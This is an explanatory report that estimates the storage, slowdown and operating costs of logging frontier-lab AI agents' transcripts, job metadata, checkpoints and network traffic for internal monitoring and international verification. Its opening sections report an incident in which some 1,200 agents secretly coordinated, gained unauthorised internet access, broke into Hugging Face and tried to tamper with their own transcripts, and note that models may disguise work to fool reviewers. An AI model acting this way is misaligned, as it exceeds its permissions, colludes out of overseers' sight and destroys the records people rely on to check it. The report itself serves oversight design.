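# What it costs to log the activity of AI agents at a frontier lab: storage, slowdown and operation

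## What an agent log contains and where its costs arise

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes text, calls a tool such as a command line or a search engine, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes the task or somebody stops it. An agent log is the record of that activity. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, now run large numbers of agents on their own research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems write most of the code inside these companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that the share of its research work that AI systems completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

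Recording all of that work puts extra load on chips and networks, fills disks, and produces logs that someone has to read. The size of these costs depends first on what goes into the log.

### One turn of an agent session

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training job runs at half its usual speed. The agent's session begins with the *instructions*, which are the developer's standing directions on how to behave and which tools to use, followed by the researcher's request.

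The model then writes *reasoning* (also called chain of thought), the working notes it produces before it acts. It might guess that the machines are waiting for data and decide to look at the job's output file. Next it makes a *tool call*, a short structured request that names a tool and its arguments, here a command to print the last thousand lines of that file. The harness, the program that runs the model in its loop, executes the command and returns the *tool output*, in this case the thousand lines. That completes one turn. On the next turn the model re-reads everything so far and adds more. A log only needs to store what each turn adds, a practice called incremental logging. The *transcript* is the ordered record of the whole session, from the instructions to the last tool output.

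*Job metadata* covers the facts about a computing job other than its content. If the agent restarts the slow training job, the cluster's scheduling software records who launched it, when, on which machines, and with which code and model. Steps within a session have similar metadata. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that OpenTelemetry, a shared standard for monitoring software, represents each agent run, model call and tool call as a "span", a timed step with its duration and token count. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry for a single tool call that links the call to its session, the agent's plan at that moment and the permission the agent used. An investigator could use such entries to find which calls relied on a certain permission after the plan changed.

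Proposed formats for session logs roughly follow this outline. In *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a log opens with identifiers for the session and for its parent, if another session started it, and names the harness, agent and models involved. The events follow in order. Each tool call has two events linked by a shared identifier, one with the arguments before the tool runs and one afterwards with the result, or with hashes (short fingerprints of data).

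Designers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *Agentic process evidence* asks for the most complete log the harness can produce, including the chain of thought. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a log that shows signs of tampering, deliberately leaves the reasoning out. Each of its entries has eight fields, including the action the model proposed, the command that actually ran and, where one agent works for another, which agent asked which. That may well be enough for an operator who wants to know why a database vanished. It is less suited to checking compliance with a limit on research, because much of research is thinking. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, wants inspectors to be able to catch AI systems that think through prohibited ideas as well as those that write code for them, and a log of actions would miss the thinking.

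### Who wants the record

Developers want logs so that they can monitor their own agents. Chan and colleagues recount the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were assigned to complete cyber evaluations in isolation from one another. The agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Because agents can do this, a log within an agent's reach is weak evidence of what that agent did.

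Since then outsiders have begun to ask to see such records too. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the White House's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors, and that one of them, Apollo Research, will see the behaviours that OpenAI's systems flagged and the records of interventions.

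If states agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check that the others were complying, which is called verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a bilateral agreement in which the United States and China check each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that without such checks, states may be unable to make otherwise attractive deals, much as two players in a prisoner's dilemma fail to cooperate even though both would gain. That report and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) use the same two terms. The *Prover* runs the data centre and tries to show compliance, perhaps falsely, and the *Verifier* checks. Baker and colleagues, who took the terms from computer security, allow the Prover to be a company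 or a government, and the Verifier to be a government body or a third party. Under some agreements, every state has both roles at once.

According to Baker and colleagues, the Verifier must confirm both that the Prover's declared computing is what the Prover claims and follows the rules, and that no undeclared computing is going on. Job metadata is relevant to both tasks. In the "compute accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the Verifier checks the registry, and the Prover then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

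Early proposals of this kind focused on large training runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, including inspections in which officials interview a developer's staff and audit its documents and training transcripts (records of training runs, not agent sessions). Limits on research are harder to check because research leaves a smaller footprint. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 AI chips can supply.

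Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement comes into force. If so, much of the evidence about research would be in agent logs. He adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people. Two of the 28 mechanisms in his catalogue rely directly on such records. Under one, an organisation keeps an auditable record of important activities and discloses selected parts on request. Under the other, automated classifiers scan the prompts, tool use and outputs of every model running on monitored chips. Labs already run similar classifiers to catch misuse, so Scher expects little trouble in adding AI research to the list of prohibited uses. He thinks it would be much harder to prove to an outside inspector that the monitoring covers everything. Logging also doesn't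 address the problem he ranks as hardest, a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

Support for such a regime depends partly on its price. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose thresholds beyond which labs would shift resources away from the riskiest automated research. They also want better verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can still reach agreements. Because they are unsure that slowing down would do more good than harm, they favour preparations that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger turns out to be small. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a more ambitious scheme, in which a data centre that trains AI would have to show that it runs the code it claims to run, and guesses that its chip rules would raise chip prices by a few percent.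 That guess covers registration and inspections but not the cost of the records themselves.

### Hashes, attestations and retention periods

A *hash* is a string of fixed length, here 32 bytes, that a standard function computes from data of any size. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and nobody can in practice recover the data from the hash. Handing over the hash of a record therefore commits the Prover to the record's contents without revealing them, so the hash is also called a *hash commitment*.

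An *attestation* is a statement, signed by a piece of hardware, about the software it has loaded. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a related idea, a processor that issues "receipts" for which data a chip processed and how. Some AI chips can produce attestations in *confidential computing (CC) mode*, which also encrypts data while the chip works on it. Signatures have to stay hard to forge for as long as anyone relies on them, and thezvi reports in *AI #197* that US agencies and large technology firms are already urging a rapid move to new cryptography.

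The *retention period* is how long the Prover must keep the records. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), either the agreement sets this period or the Prover chooses it so that it can later prove it followed the rules.

### The four places where cost arises

*Capturing*, or making the record while the agent runs, takes engineering time and can slow the agent's work. No single point in the system provides the whole record. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) compares two sources, the transcript that an agent tool writes to disk and the log of the gateway, a relay through which the agent's requests to a model pass. The gateway log shows which model actually answered but does not identify the task. The transcript records the session but cannot confirm the model, and neither source shows whether anyone accepted the finished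 work. When agents work together, records of each agent's own calls also leave out the messages and hand-offs between agents, which *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats as a separate level of logging. Cankaya and colleagues instead capture at the edge of the data centre, with devices that hash all traffic in and out and must handle millions of packets a second with as little added delay as possible.

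*Protecting* the record means guarding it against change and leaks. An agent may try to alter its own log, as in the Hugging Face incident, and a Verifier has to allow for an operator doing the same. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) specifies that, for every action the rules cover, the log must bind together which agent acted, the action's inputs and outputs, and its position in the sequence. If anyone, including the operator, later changes any of these, a checker must be able to reject the log and identify the altered entry. Leaks matter because an agent log from a frontier lab is full of code and research ideas. Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between openness and security as the central political obstacle to some agreements. Protection requires hashing, signatures, separate machines that agents cannot reach and, in some designs,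 CC mode.

*Storing* the log takes up disk space for the length of the retention period. A lab that wants a record of what an agent wrote has to keep the outputs, because it cannot rely on running the agent again to recover them. Models on present hardware do not reproduce their outputs bit for bit, as *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* points out, so a second run may well go differently.

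*Reading* is the cost of getting an answer out of the log. If each agent writes its own file, following one request through several agents requires joining the files first. Formats also differ. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that existing tools record different things and that few cover all of reasoning, tool use, messages between agents and changes to the outside world. Scher would leave most of the reading to automated reviewers and call in people only when something looks wrong, although users and models may disguise their work to fool the reviewer. Reading for a Verifier can also require a separate facility. Cankaya and colleagues assume a secure cluster, separate from the others, that checks the original data without showing it to the Verifier.

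### Units, and the four designs

Agents produce text at a rate, which later sections give in tokens a second. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, here about 4 bytes. Storage comes in terabytes (a trillion bytes, or some 250 billion tokens) and petabytes (a thousand terabytes). The retention period turns the rate into an amount:

stored bytes = agents × tokens per second per agent × bytes per token × seconds of retention

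This report's worked example, the *reference deployment*, has 30,000 agents running at once, each adding 50 tokens, or 200 bytes, a second to its transcript. At that rate, one agent would take about 158 years to fill a terabyte.

Slowdown is expressed as a percentage of accelerator throughput. Accelerators are the specialised chips that run AI models, and throughput is the number of tokens they process per second. If a logging setting cuts a cluster's output from 1,000 tokens per second to 950, throughput falls by 5%, and the lab needs slightly over 5% more chips to do the same work. In a data centre of 100,000 accelerators, the scale Cankaya and colleagues design for, each percentage point of slowdown equals the output of 1,000 chips. Latency, the delay on a single step, can rise without reducing throughput, because the chip can serve other agents while one agent waits a few milliseconds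 for a log entry to reach the disk.

Four designs for the log combine these costs differently. Under *full retention*, the developer keeps every transcript and tool output in full for a set period. With *hash commitments*, the Verifier receives a 32-byte fingerprint of each record, and the developer keeps the originals in case the Verifier asks for them. With *sampling*, the developer keeps, or a reviewer examines, a random share of the records. In a *summarised log*, a model or fixed rules produce a shorter account of each session, which the developer keeps instead of the transcript or alongside it.

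## How much data transcripts and tool outputs produce

The earlier formula for the size of a log needs one more term, for compression:

stored bytes = agents at once × tokens added per second × bytes per token × seconds ÷ compression ratio

The compression ratio is the size of the data before compression divided by its size afterwards, so a ratio of 3 means the files shrink to a third of their original size. "Agents at once" means the average number running at any moment, which can be much smaller than the number a lab starts each day. A lab that starts a million agents a day, each running for 43 minutes, has about 30,000 at once.

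Because the terms multiply, a tenfold error in any of them is a tenfold error in the answer.

### The reference deployment

The best public figure for the number of agents comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. The figure excludes any agents on Anthropic's other internal platforms and the agents its customers run.

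The rate of 50 tokens a second per agent is an assumption, because the figures that journalists took from Anthropic's post are for agents, decisions and transcripts, not tokens. An agent's transcript would grow at this rate if the agent finished a turn every 40 seconds and each turn added 2,000 tokens. For example, the model might spend ten seconds writing 500 tokens, then a tool might run for 30 seconds and return the other 1,500. An agent that waits an hour for a training job adds almost nothing in that hour, while one that prints long files adds far more than 50 tokens a second.

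With those two inputs and 4 bytes a token, the arithmetic is short:

- 30,000 agents × 50 tokens = 1.5 million tokens a second
- 1.5 million tokens × 4 bytes = 6 megabytes (MB, a million bytes) a second
- 6 MB × 86,400 seconds = about 0.52 terabytes (TB) a day
- 0.52 TB × 365 days = about 190 TB a year

These totals assume no compression. A year of this data would fit on eight 24 TB hard disks, not counting backup copies.

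Both inputs could easily be too low. Labs are adding agents, which raises the first, and nobody outside the labs knows the second. The table shows the results if either or both are ten times higher.

| Agents at once | Tokens a second, each | Data per second | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 50 | 6 MB | 0.52 TB | 190 TB |
| 30,000 | 500 | 60 MB | 5.2 TB | 1.9 petabytes (PB) |
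| 300,000 | 50 | 60 MB | 5.2 TB | 1.9 PB |
| 300,000 | 500 | 600 MB | 52 TB | 19 PB |

Growth could move a lab down this table quickly. If the number of agents doubled every four months, 30,000 agents would become 300,000 in a little over 13 months. A lab that started at the reference rate and grew at that pace would log about 640 TB in its first year instead of 190 TB, mostly in the final months.

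### Storing each turn once

These figures all assume incremental logging, which saves only what is new at each turn. The easiest method is to save every request with its reply, but the harness sends the model the whole conversation at every turn, so each saved request repeats everything in the one before.

Consider a session of 100 turns that each add 2,000 tokens. The finished transcript has 200,000 tokens, or 0.8 MB. The first request and its reply hold 2,000 tokens, the second pair holds 4,000, and the hundredth holds all 200,000. Added up, they come to

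2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens

or about 40 MB. Almost all of that is repetition. For a session of *n* turns of equal size, saving every request takes (*n* + 1)/2 times as much space as saving each turn once, which is 50.5 times for 100 turns. The waste gets worse as sessions get longer. If every session in the reference deployment looked like this one, saving whole requests would produce 26 TB a day and 9.6 PB a year.

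Companies' published counts of the tokens their models process are a misleading guide to log size because they normally include tokens the models re-read. For long agent sessions, these counts can be dozens of times larger than the number of tokens a log needs to hold.

Incremental logging is more complicated because the model does not always see the whole transcript. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, and when a conversation approaches that limit, many harnesses perform a *compaction*, replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary. Some harnesses also drop old tool outputs. An incremental log therefore has to record each of these edits as an event, along with the text of any summary. Otherwise an investigator might conclude that an agent ignored a warning when the harness had removed it from the conversation 50 turns earlier.

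A lab can guard against such mistakes by storing a hash of each request as the harness sent it. To find out what was in the model's context at turn 80, the investigator rebuilds the request from the logged events, hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. The hashes for a 100-turn session take up 3.2 kilobytes (kB, a thousand bytes) at 32 bytes each, compared with 40 MB for the requests themselves.

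Text also repeats between sessions. Every session on a platform might open with the same 10,000 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions, which is 40 kB of text. If a lab runs 50 million sessions a week, copying that text into every transcript would take 2 TB a week, more than half of the data the whole reference deployment produces weekly. Storing the text once and putting only its hash in each transcript would reduce this to 1.6 gigabytes (GB, a billion bytes) a week.

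### Bytes per token

Four bytes a token is a reasonable average for English prose and code in plain text. The same tokens can take up half as much space or 50 times as much, depending on how the lab records them.

The most compact simple option is to store token numbers. Each token is an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary, so a number is enough to identify it. With a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, each number needs about 17.6 bits (log₂ 200,000), or 2.2 bytes. That is 45% less than plain text, but only if the software packs the numbers tightly. Programs often store whole numbers in 32 bits, or 4 bytes, which eliminates the saving.

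Token numbers also record exactly what the model read or wrote. The text alone does not always do this, because the same text can sometimes split into tokens in more than one way. This could matter to a Verifier, since the scheme that Cankaya and colleagues have in mind includes replaying recorded inputs and outputs to confirm that they match. But nobody can read token numbers without the vocabulary they refer to, so the lab has to keep every version of every vocabulary for as long as it keeps the logs. Tool outputs start out as text anyway, and two models with different vocabularies would number the same output differently.

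Text in JSON, a common format that labels each item of data with a name, is at the other end. When a model streams its answer, the user sees the words as the model produces them, and each small piece travels in its own JSON message. Cankaya and colleagues put the overhead at about 200 bytes per output token, which they call an upper bound because it assumes one token per message and a message may carry several. A log that saved these messages unchanged would use up to 204 bytes for a 4-byte token.

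Labels, times and identifiers add little to a log's size when they are recorded once per turn. If they take up 1,000 bytes in a turn of 2,000 tokens, the overhead is half a byte per token.

| How the log stores the tokens | Bytes per token | Reference deployment, per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, compressed 3 to 1 (assumed) | 1.3 | 0.17 TB | 63 TB |
| Token numbers, tightly packed | 2.2 | 0.29 TB | 104 TB |
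| Plain text | 4 | 0.52 TB | 190 TB |
| Plain text, 1,000 bytes of labels per turn | 4.5 | 0.58 TB | 213 TB |
| One JSON message per token | up to 204 | 26 TB | 9.6 PB |

The figure in the last row is too high for agents, because tool outputs come back in one piece and only the model's own writing streams token by token.

Compression programs replace repeated passages with short pointers to the first occurrence. General-purpose programs such as gzip typically shrink English text to between a quarter and two fifths of its size. Agent transcripts should compress at least as well, because agents print the same file several times, run the same tests after each edit and get nearly identical error messages. JSON labels also compress well, which removes much of the overhead in the table's last two rows. But a 3 to 1 ratio for transcripts is a guess based on ordinary text. A lab could measure its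 own ratio by compressing a day of its logs.

A lab has to compress its data before encrypting it, because good encryption makes data look random and random data does not compress. Savings from different methods also overlap. Packing token numbers into 18 bits removes some of the patterns that a compressor would use, so a 1.8-fold saving from packing and a threefold saving from compression won't combine into a full 5.4-fold saving.

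### Tool outputs, files and screenshots

The amount of text a model can write is limited by how fast it generates, but tool outputs have no such limit. A single command can return anything from one line to a gigabyte.

In the earlier example, an agent printed the last thousand lines of a training job's output file. At 100 bytes a line, that is 100 kB, or 25,000 tokens, which is more than twelve of the 2,000-token turns used above. The whole file might be a gigabyte. A lab has to decide whether to log only the part of the output that the harness showed to the model or everything the tool produced. The part the model saw helps explain why the agent acted as it did, but finding out what the training job was really doing requires the full output. If 300 of the 30,000 agents each produced one gigabyte file a day and the lab kept them all, that would add 300 GB a day, more than half the volume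 of all the text in the reference deployment.

Images have a similar effect. Agents that operate a web browser or a desktop work from screenshots, and a 1 MB screenshot takes as much space as 250,000 tokens of text, more than the entire 100-turn session. If 1% of the agents in the reference deployment each saved one such screenshot a minute, they would produce 5 MB a second, nearly doubling the log. If every agent did so, the screenshots would come to 43 TB a day. A lab can reduce this volume by lowering the resolution, storing only the region that changed, or keeping only the screenshots that came before a click, but each method loses some evidence of what the agent could see.

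The best way to save space on files is to store each one once. If 10,000 agents read the same 100 kB manual, copying it into every transcript takes 1 GB. Keeping a single copy and putting its hash in each transcript takes about 420 kB. This loses nothing as long as the lab keeps every version that an agent read. If the lab keeps only the latest version, an investigator can tell from the hash that the file has changed but not what it used to contain.

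### One long session, measured

Good measurements of real sessions are rarer than estimates, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has published a detailed analysis of one long run. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) studied a session from the CRUX project, which gives an agent a research question from a finished but unpublished machine-learning paper and asks it to write its own paper. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7. An *orchestrator*, the agent in charge, made 554 tool calls and launched sub-agents 79 times to do parts of the work. A human operator sent 57 messages to help with practical problems such as permissions.

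The run generated 13 million tokens, or 52 MB at 4 bytes each. The paper separately reports 14.5 million "new-work tokens", or 58 MB. The reference deployment logs 52 MB every nine seconds, which adds up to the text of about 10,000 such runs a day. A single agent adding 50 tokens a second would take three days to produce 13 million tokens.

Sub-agents accounted for 89% of the tokens, so a log that recorded only the orchestrator would miss that 89%. Each sub-agent launch averaged about 146,000 tokens, or 0.6 MB, not far from the 200,000-token session in the example above. The orchestrator's share was about 1.4 million tokens over 580 outputs, or roughly 2,500 each, so turns of 2,000 tokens also look realistic.

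In this run, the harness compacted the orchestrator's conversation eight times, dividing it into nine stretches of about 64 outputs each. If the stretches were equal and each began from nothing, saving every request and reply for the orchestrator alone would have taken about 47 million tokens, or 190 MB, compared with less than 6 MB for its incremental transcript. Without the compactions, that total would have been about nine times as large.

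A complete log of this run would probably be larger than 52 MB. The paper describes the 13 million tokens as generated, which suggests that they are mostly the models' own writing. Tool outputs would then add to the total. If the tools had returned three tokens for each one the models wrote, the log would be about 208 MB. The transcript also had gaps. When Pilditch and colleagues tried to trace how the sub-agents worked together, they found 922 cases where one session opened a file that another had written, but they could not assign a purpose to 558 of them. They suggest that the harness also record file-read results, file versions and what sub-agents send back, which would make the log larger.

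Most of the volume has little to do with new ideas. Self-review took 7.8 million tokens and writing the paper 2.9 million. Work labelled as coming up with a solution took about 22,000 tokens (88 kB), or 0.15% of the total. According to the paper, some idea generation probably falls under other labels. Even so, someone checking compliance with a limit on AI research would mostly care about a very small part of the 58 MB record, and would not know in advance which part.

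Some runs are longer. According to Pilditch and colleagues, evaluations of this sort produce millions and sometimes billions of tokens. A billion tokens of plain text takes up 4 GB.

### Checking the rate against labs' own counts

Anthropic's counts allow a rough check of the assumed 50 tokens a second per agent. Its online monitor checks every agent action before it happens, and Mint reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Thirty thousand agents working through a 31-day month add up to 80 billion agent-seconds, so each agent made about one decision every 80 seconds. If a decision corresponds to one turn of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, an agent adds 25 to 31 tokens a second, and the log grows by 95 to 115 TB a year. Reaching 50 tokens a second would take 4,000 tokens per decision. The assumed rate therefore looks somewhat high for text, though well within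 a factor of ten. If the billion decisions include some from agents on other platforms, the true rate per agent is lower still.

The number of transcripts at first suggests a much larger volume. Mint reports that a second monitoring system, which reviews agents' work afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the share flagged at one to two in every 1,000. These figures imply that the system reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If each held 200,000 tokens, Anthropic would be producing 40 to 80 TB of text a week, or 2 to 4 PB a year, which is 11 to 22 times as much as the reference deployment.

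That is probably far too high. A billion decisions a month is about 226 million a week, or only two to five per transcript. Transcripts that short would hold perhaps 5,000 to 12,000 tokens of new text, not 200,000. Anthropic may give each sub-agent its own transcript, split long sessions, or run the second system over many more agents than the 30,000. In the reference deployment, 50 to 100 million transcripts a week would average 9,000 to 18,000 tokens (36 to 73 kB), which is a similar size.

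The same uncertainty affects size estimates for the largest search of transcripts that a lab has described. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet, and picked out 9.2 million for closer review. The 481 million transcripts would take up 17 to 35 TB at 36 to 73 kB each, or 385 TB at 200,000 tokens each. Anthropic says that its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations and missed some relevant ones. Even at 200,000 tokens each, those 141,000 transcripts would take up only 113 GB, which fits on a laptop.

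OpenAI has reported tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. A trajectory is the full record of one agent's work on a task, much like a transcript. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million, and each trajectory holds 200,000 tokens, which is a guess, they total 16 to 72 TB. The reference deployment produces 78 TB in five months, slightly above that range. If each trajectory holds only 20,000 tokens, OpenAI's total would be at most about 7 TB.

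At August's rate, Anthropic's second monitoring system would read more than a billion transcripts in five months, at least twelve times OpenAI's count. Anthropic may run many more agents, and the two counts may come from different stages of a fast expansion. Much of the gap could also come from what each company counts as one record. If an orchestrator shares a task among 79 sub-agents, the work could be counted as one trajectory or 80 transcripts, with almost the same number of bytes either way.

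## Heavier records: checkpoints, network traffic and model internals

Besides the transcripts, an investigator may need to know which jobs ran, what software and data they used, what models they produced, and what the chips computed. Some of these records are tiny next to the transcripts, and some are so large that no lab could keep them all.

The table lists them from smallest to largest. There are few public figures for how many jobs a lab's agents start or how often its software changes, so those rows rest on assumptions that a lab could replace with its own counts. The rows for power readings and network traffic describe a data centre of 100,000 accelerators, while the others describe the reference deployment and the research around it. The figures in every row illustrate scale and are not measurements.

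| Record | Assumption | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 720,000 a day, 5 kB each | 3.6 GB | 1.3 TB |
| Job metadata | 720,000 jobs a day, 10 kB each | 7.2 GB | 2.6 TB |
| Software images | 100 new versions a day, 200 MB of changes each | 20 GB | 7.3 TB |
| Power readings | 16 bytes a second per accelerator | 140 GB | 50 TB |
| Transcripts, for comparison | 50 tokens a second per agent | 0.52 TB | 190 TB |
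| Training datasets | one new 20 TB dataset a week | 2.9 TB | 1 PB |
| Checkpoints, weights only | 2 TB every hour | 48 TB | 17.5 PB |
| Models from small experiments | 10,000 a day, 16 GB each | 160 TB | 58 PB |
| Checkpoints with training state | 15 TB every hour | 360 TB | 131 PB |
| Traffic at the data centre's edge | 200 bytes per output token | 3.5 PB | 1,260 PB |
| Activations | 2 MB per token | 260 PB | 95,000 PB |
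| Traffic between servers | 12,500 servers, 100 GB a second each | 108,000 PB | 39 million PB |

### Jobs, code and software

If each of the 30,000 agents starts one computing job an hour, they start 720,000 jobs a day. A 10 kB record can hold the usual facts about a job, its settings, and 32-byte hashes of the code, model and dataset. The records then total 7.2 GB a day, or 1.4% of the size of the transcripts. A job that runs on 10,000 machines needs perhaps 200 kB to list them, but few jobs are that large. Even with ten times as many jobs, a year of metadata would fit on one or two hard disks.

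Job metadata gives the number of chip-hours a job took but not how hard the chips worked. According to Baker and colleagues, an AI chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload and how well the engineers have tuned it. A Verifier therefore needs hardware measurements to know how much computing a job did. It could record each chip's power draw and multiply it by the chip's energy efficiency to estimate the number of operations. A 16-byte reading every second from 100,000 accelerators takes 50 TB a year, about a quarter of the transcript volume. Keeping only one average per minute would cut this to less than 1 TB but would hide short bursts of work. Power is also an imperfect guide to the number of operations, because it depends on data movement, leakage and the precision of the arithmetic.

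Code changes take up even less space than job metadata. If each agent submits one 100-line change an hour, at 50 bytes a line, the total is 3.6 GB a day. Much of this text is already in the transcripts, because the agent wrote it in a tool call. A separate code history is still worth keeping, because it shows which version of the code each job ran.

Software images could take up far more if the lab saved a fresh copy for every job. An image packages the libraries and programs that a job needs, and 20 GB is a plausible size for AI work, so copies for 720,000 jobs would take 14.4 PB a day. But most jobs share an image, and image formats store software in layers, so a new version that changes 200 MB adds only 200 MB. A hundred such versions a day would add 20 GB. The lab has to stop its usual clean-up tools from deleting old images, or it will later have records of jobs that it cannot run again.

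### Datasets

According to slides from Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2025), a supercomputing centre at a US national laboratory, the datasets used to train language models range from 1 to 20 TB. A 20 TB dataset takes up as much storage as about five and a half weeks of transcripts in the reference deployment. Baker and colleagues note that labs already have reasons to keep training data, because they use it for several runs and for debugging.

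Agents doing research on training data will filter, mix and reorder it many times, producing many variants. A lab that saved one complete 20 TB variant every day would store 7.3 PB a year. It could instead keep the original data, the program that produced each variant and a hash of the result, then rebuild a variant on request. But if the program has a language model rewrite the documents, the lab has to keep the rewritten text in full unless it can reproduce the model's output exactly.

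### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes 2 TB. Saving a copy every hour for a year takes 2 TB × 8,760 copies, or about 17.5 PB, which is 92 times the size of the reference deployment's transcripts.

The real files are larger because resuming a training run also requires the optimiser state, a set of running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for every parameter. MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf benchmarks, put the full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model at 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimiser state. Later slides from OpenSFS (2026), an organisation that supports file systems for supercomputers, give 18 TB for the same benchmark. Keeping a 15 TB checkpoint every hour would take 131 PB of storage a year.

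Labs write checkpoints far more often than that on the largest clusters, to limit how much work a hardware failure destroys. Meta had 419 failures in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 accelerators. MLCommons used that record, and a rule of thumb that there should be about 20 checkpoints between failures, to calculate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need a checkpoint every 1.5 minutes, which means writing over 14 PB a day. A lab needs only the latest few copies to recover from a failure and can overwrite the rest. If an agreement required it to keep them all, its stored data would grow by more than 5,000 PB a year.

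Practice seems closer to the hourly figure. VAST Data's *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* surveyed 40 training runs, each on more than 1,024 chips, and counted over 85,000 checkpoints, or about 2,100 per run. VAST, which sells storage systems, surveyed clusters at AI cloud providers, so its results may not apply to frontier labs' own data centres. At 15 TB each, 2,100 checkpoints would take 32 PB. Most runs would have needed less, since some models had as few as 45 billion parameters.

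A Verifier may want old checkpoints to test whether a declared training run really happened. In the method Baker and colleagues describe, the Verifier picks two adjacent checkpoints at random, re-runs the training between them and compares the result. The spacing of the checkpoints determines how much computation each test takes. For a 90-day run on 100,000 accelerators, the Prover stores 32 PB if it saves checkpoints hourly, and re-running one interval takes 100,000 accelerator-hours. Daily checkpoints reduce storage to 1.35 PB but raise the re-run to 2.4 million accelerator-hours. A test facility with 1,000 accelerators would need about four days to re-run an hourly interval and 100 days to re-run a daily one.

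A few random tests would probably also miss a Prover that joined segments from different training runs and presented them as one, because the only discrepancy would be at the join. Baker and colleagues suggest also running checks that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the model's weights. The Prover would then have to keep every checkpoint at least until those checks had run.

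Small experiments may add more data than the large runs. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. If a third of the agents each trained one such model a day and the lab kept only the final weights, those weights would add 160 TB a day, more than three times as much as saving the trillion-parameter model's weights every hour. Small experiments take little compute to repeat, so a lab could delete most of the models and keep the code, data and settings that produced them.

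### Network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues would require the Prover to keep the original of all the traffic that their device hashes at the edge of the data centre. To find out whether this is affordable, they estimated the storage for a data centre that serves a model to outside customers:

- 100,000 accelerators × 2,000 tokens a second = 200 million tokens a second
- 200 million tokens × 200 bytes = 40 GB a second
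- 40 GB × 31.5 million seconds = about 1,260 PB a year
- 1,260 PB ÷ 28 TB per hard disk = 45,000 disks
- 45,000 disks × €500 = about €22.5 million

The rate of 2,000 tokens a second is close to what DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reports for its own servers, about 14,800 tokens a second for eight chips, or 1,850 per chip. The 200 bytes are the JSON wrapping around each streamed token. Cankaya and colleagues judge the cost to be less than 1% of that of such a data centre. Their price covers a single copy on bare disks. On the same assumptions, the Verifier's hashes would take another 200 PB.

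The total is about 6,600 times the transcript volume of the reference deployment, because the data centre handles 133 times as many tokens a second and each token takes 50 times as much space.

Cankaya and colleagues call the result a pessimistic upper bound because it assumes extremely inefficient storage. Nearly all of the 1,260 PB is repeated wrapping. Putting ten tokens in each message would reduce the average to about 24 bytes a token, or 150 PB a year. Storing only the text and rebuilding the wrapping when needed would reduce it to 4 bytes a token, or 25 PB, which fits on 900 disks. If the text then compressed 3 to 1, it would take up 8.4 PB and fit on 300 disks costing about €150,000. The rebuilt messages have to match the originals byte for byte, because the hashes cover the traffic as it was sent. The Prover therefore has to store the few details that vary between messages, such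 as identifiers and times, or work them out.

The estimate may be too low because it leaves out the prompts that customers send. The reason given is that the wrapping would outweigh them by about ten to one, even with 20 times as many input tokens as output tokens. That ratio seems to count only one byte per input token. At 4 bytes, the inputs would add 80 bytes for every output token and raise the total by 40%, to about 1,760 PB.

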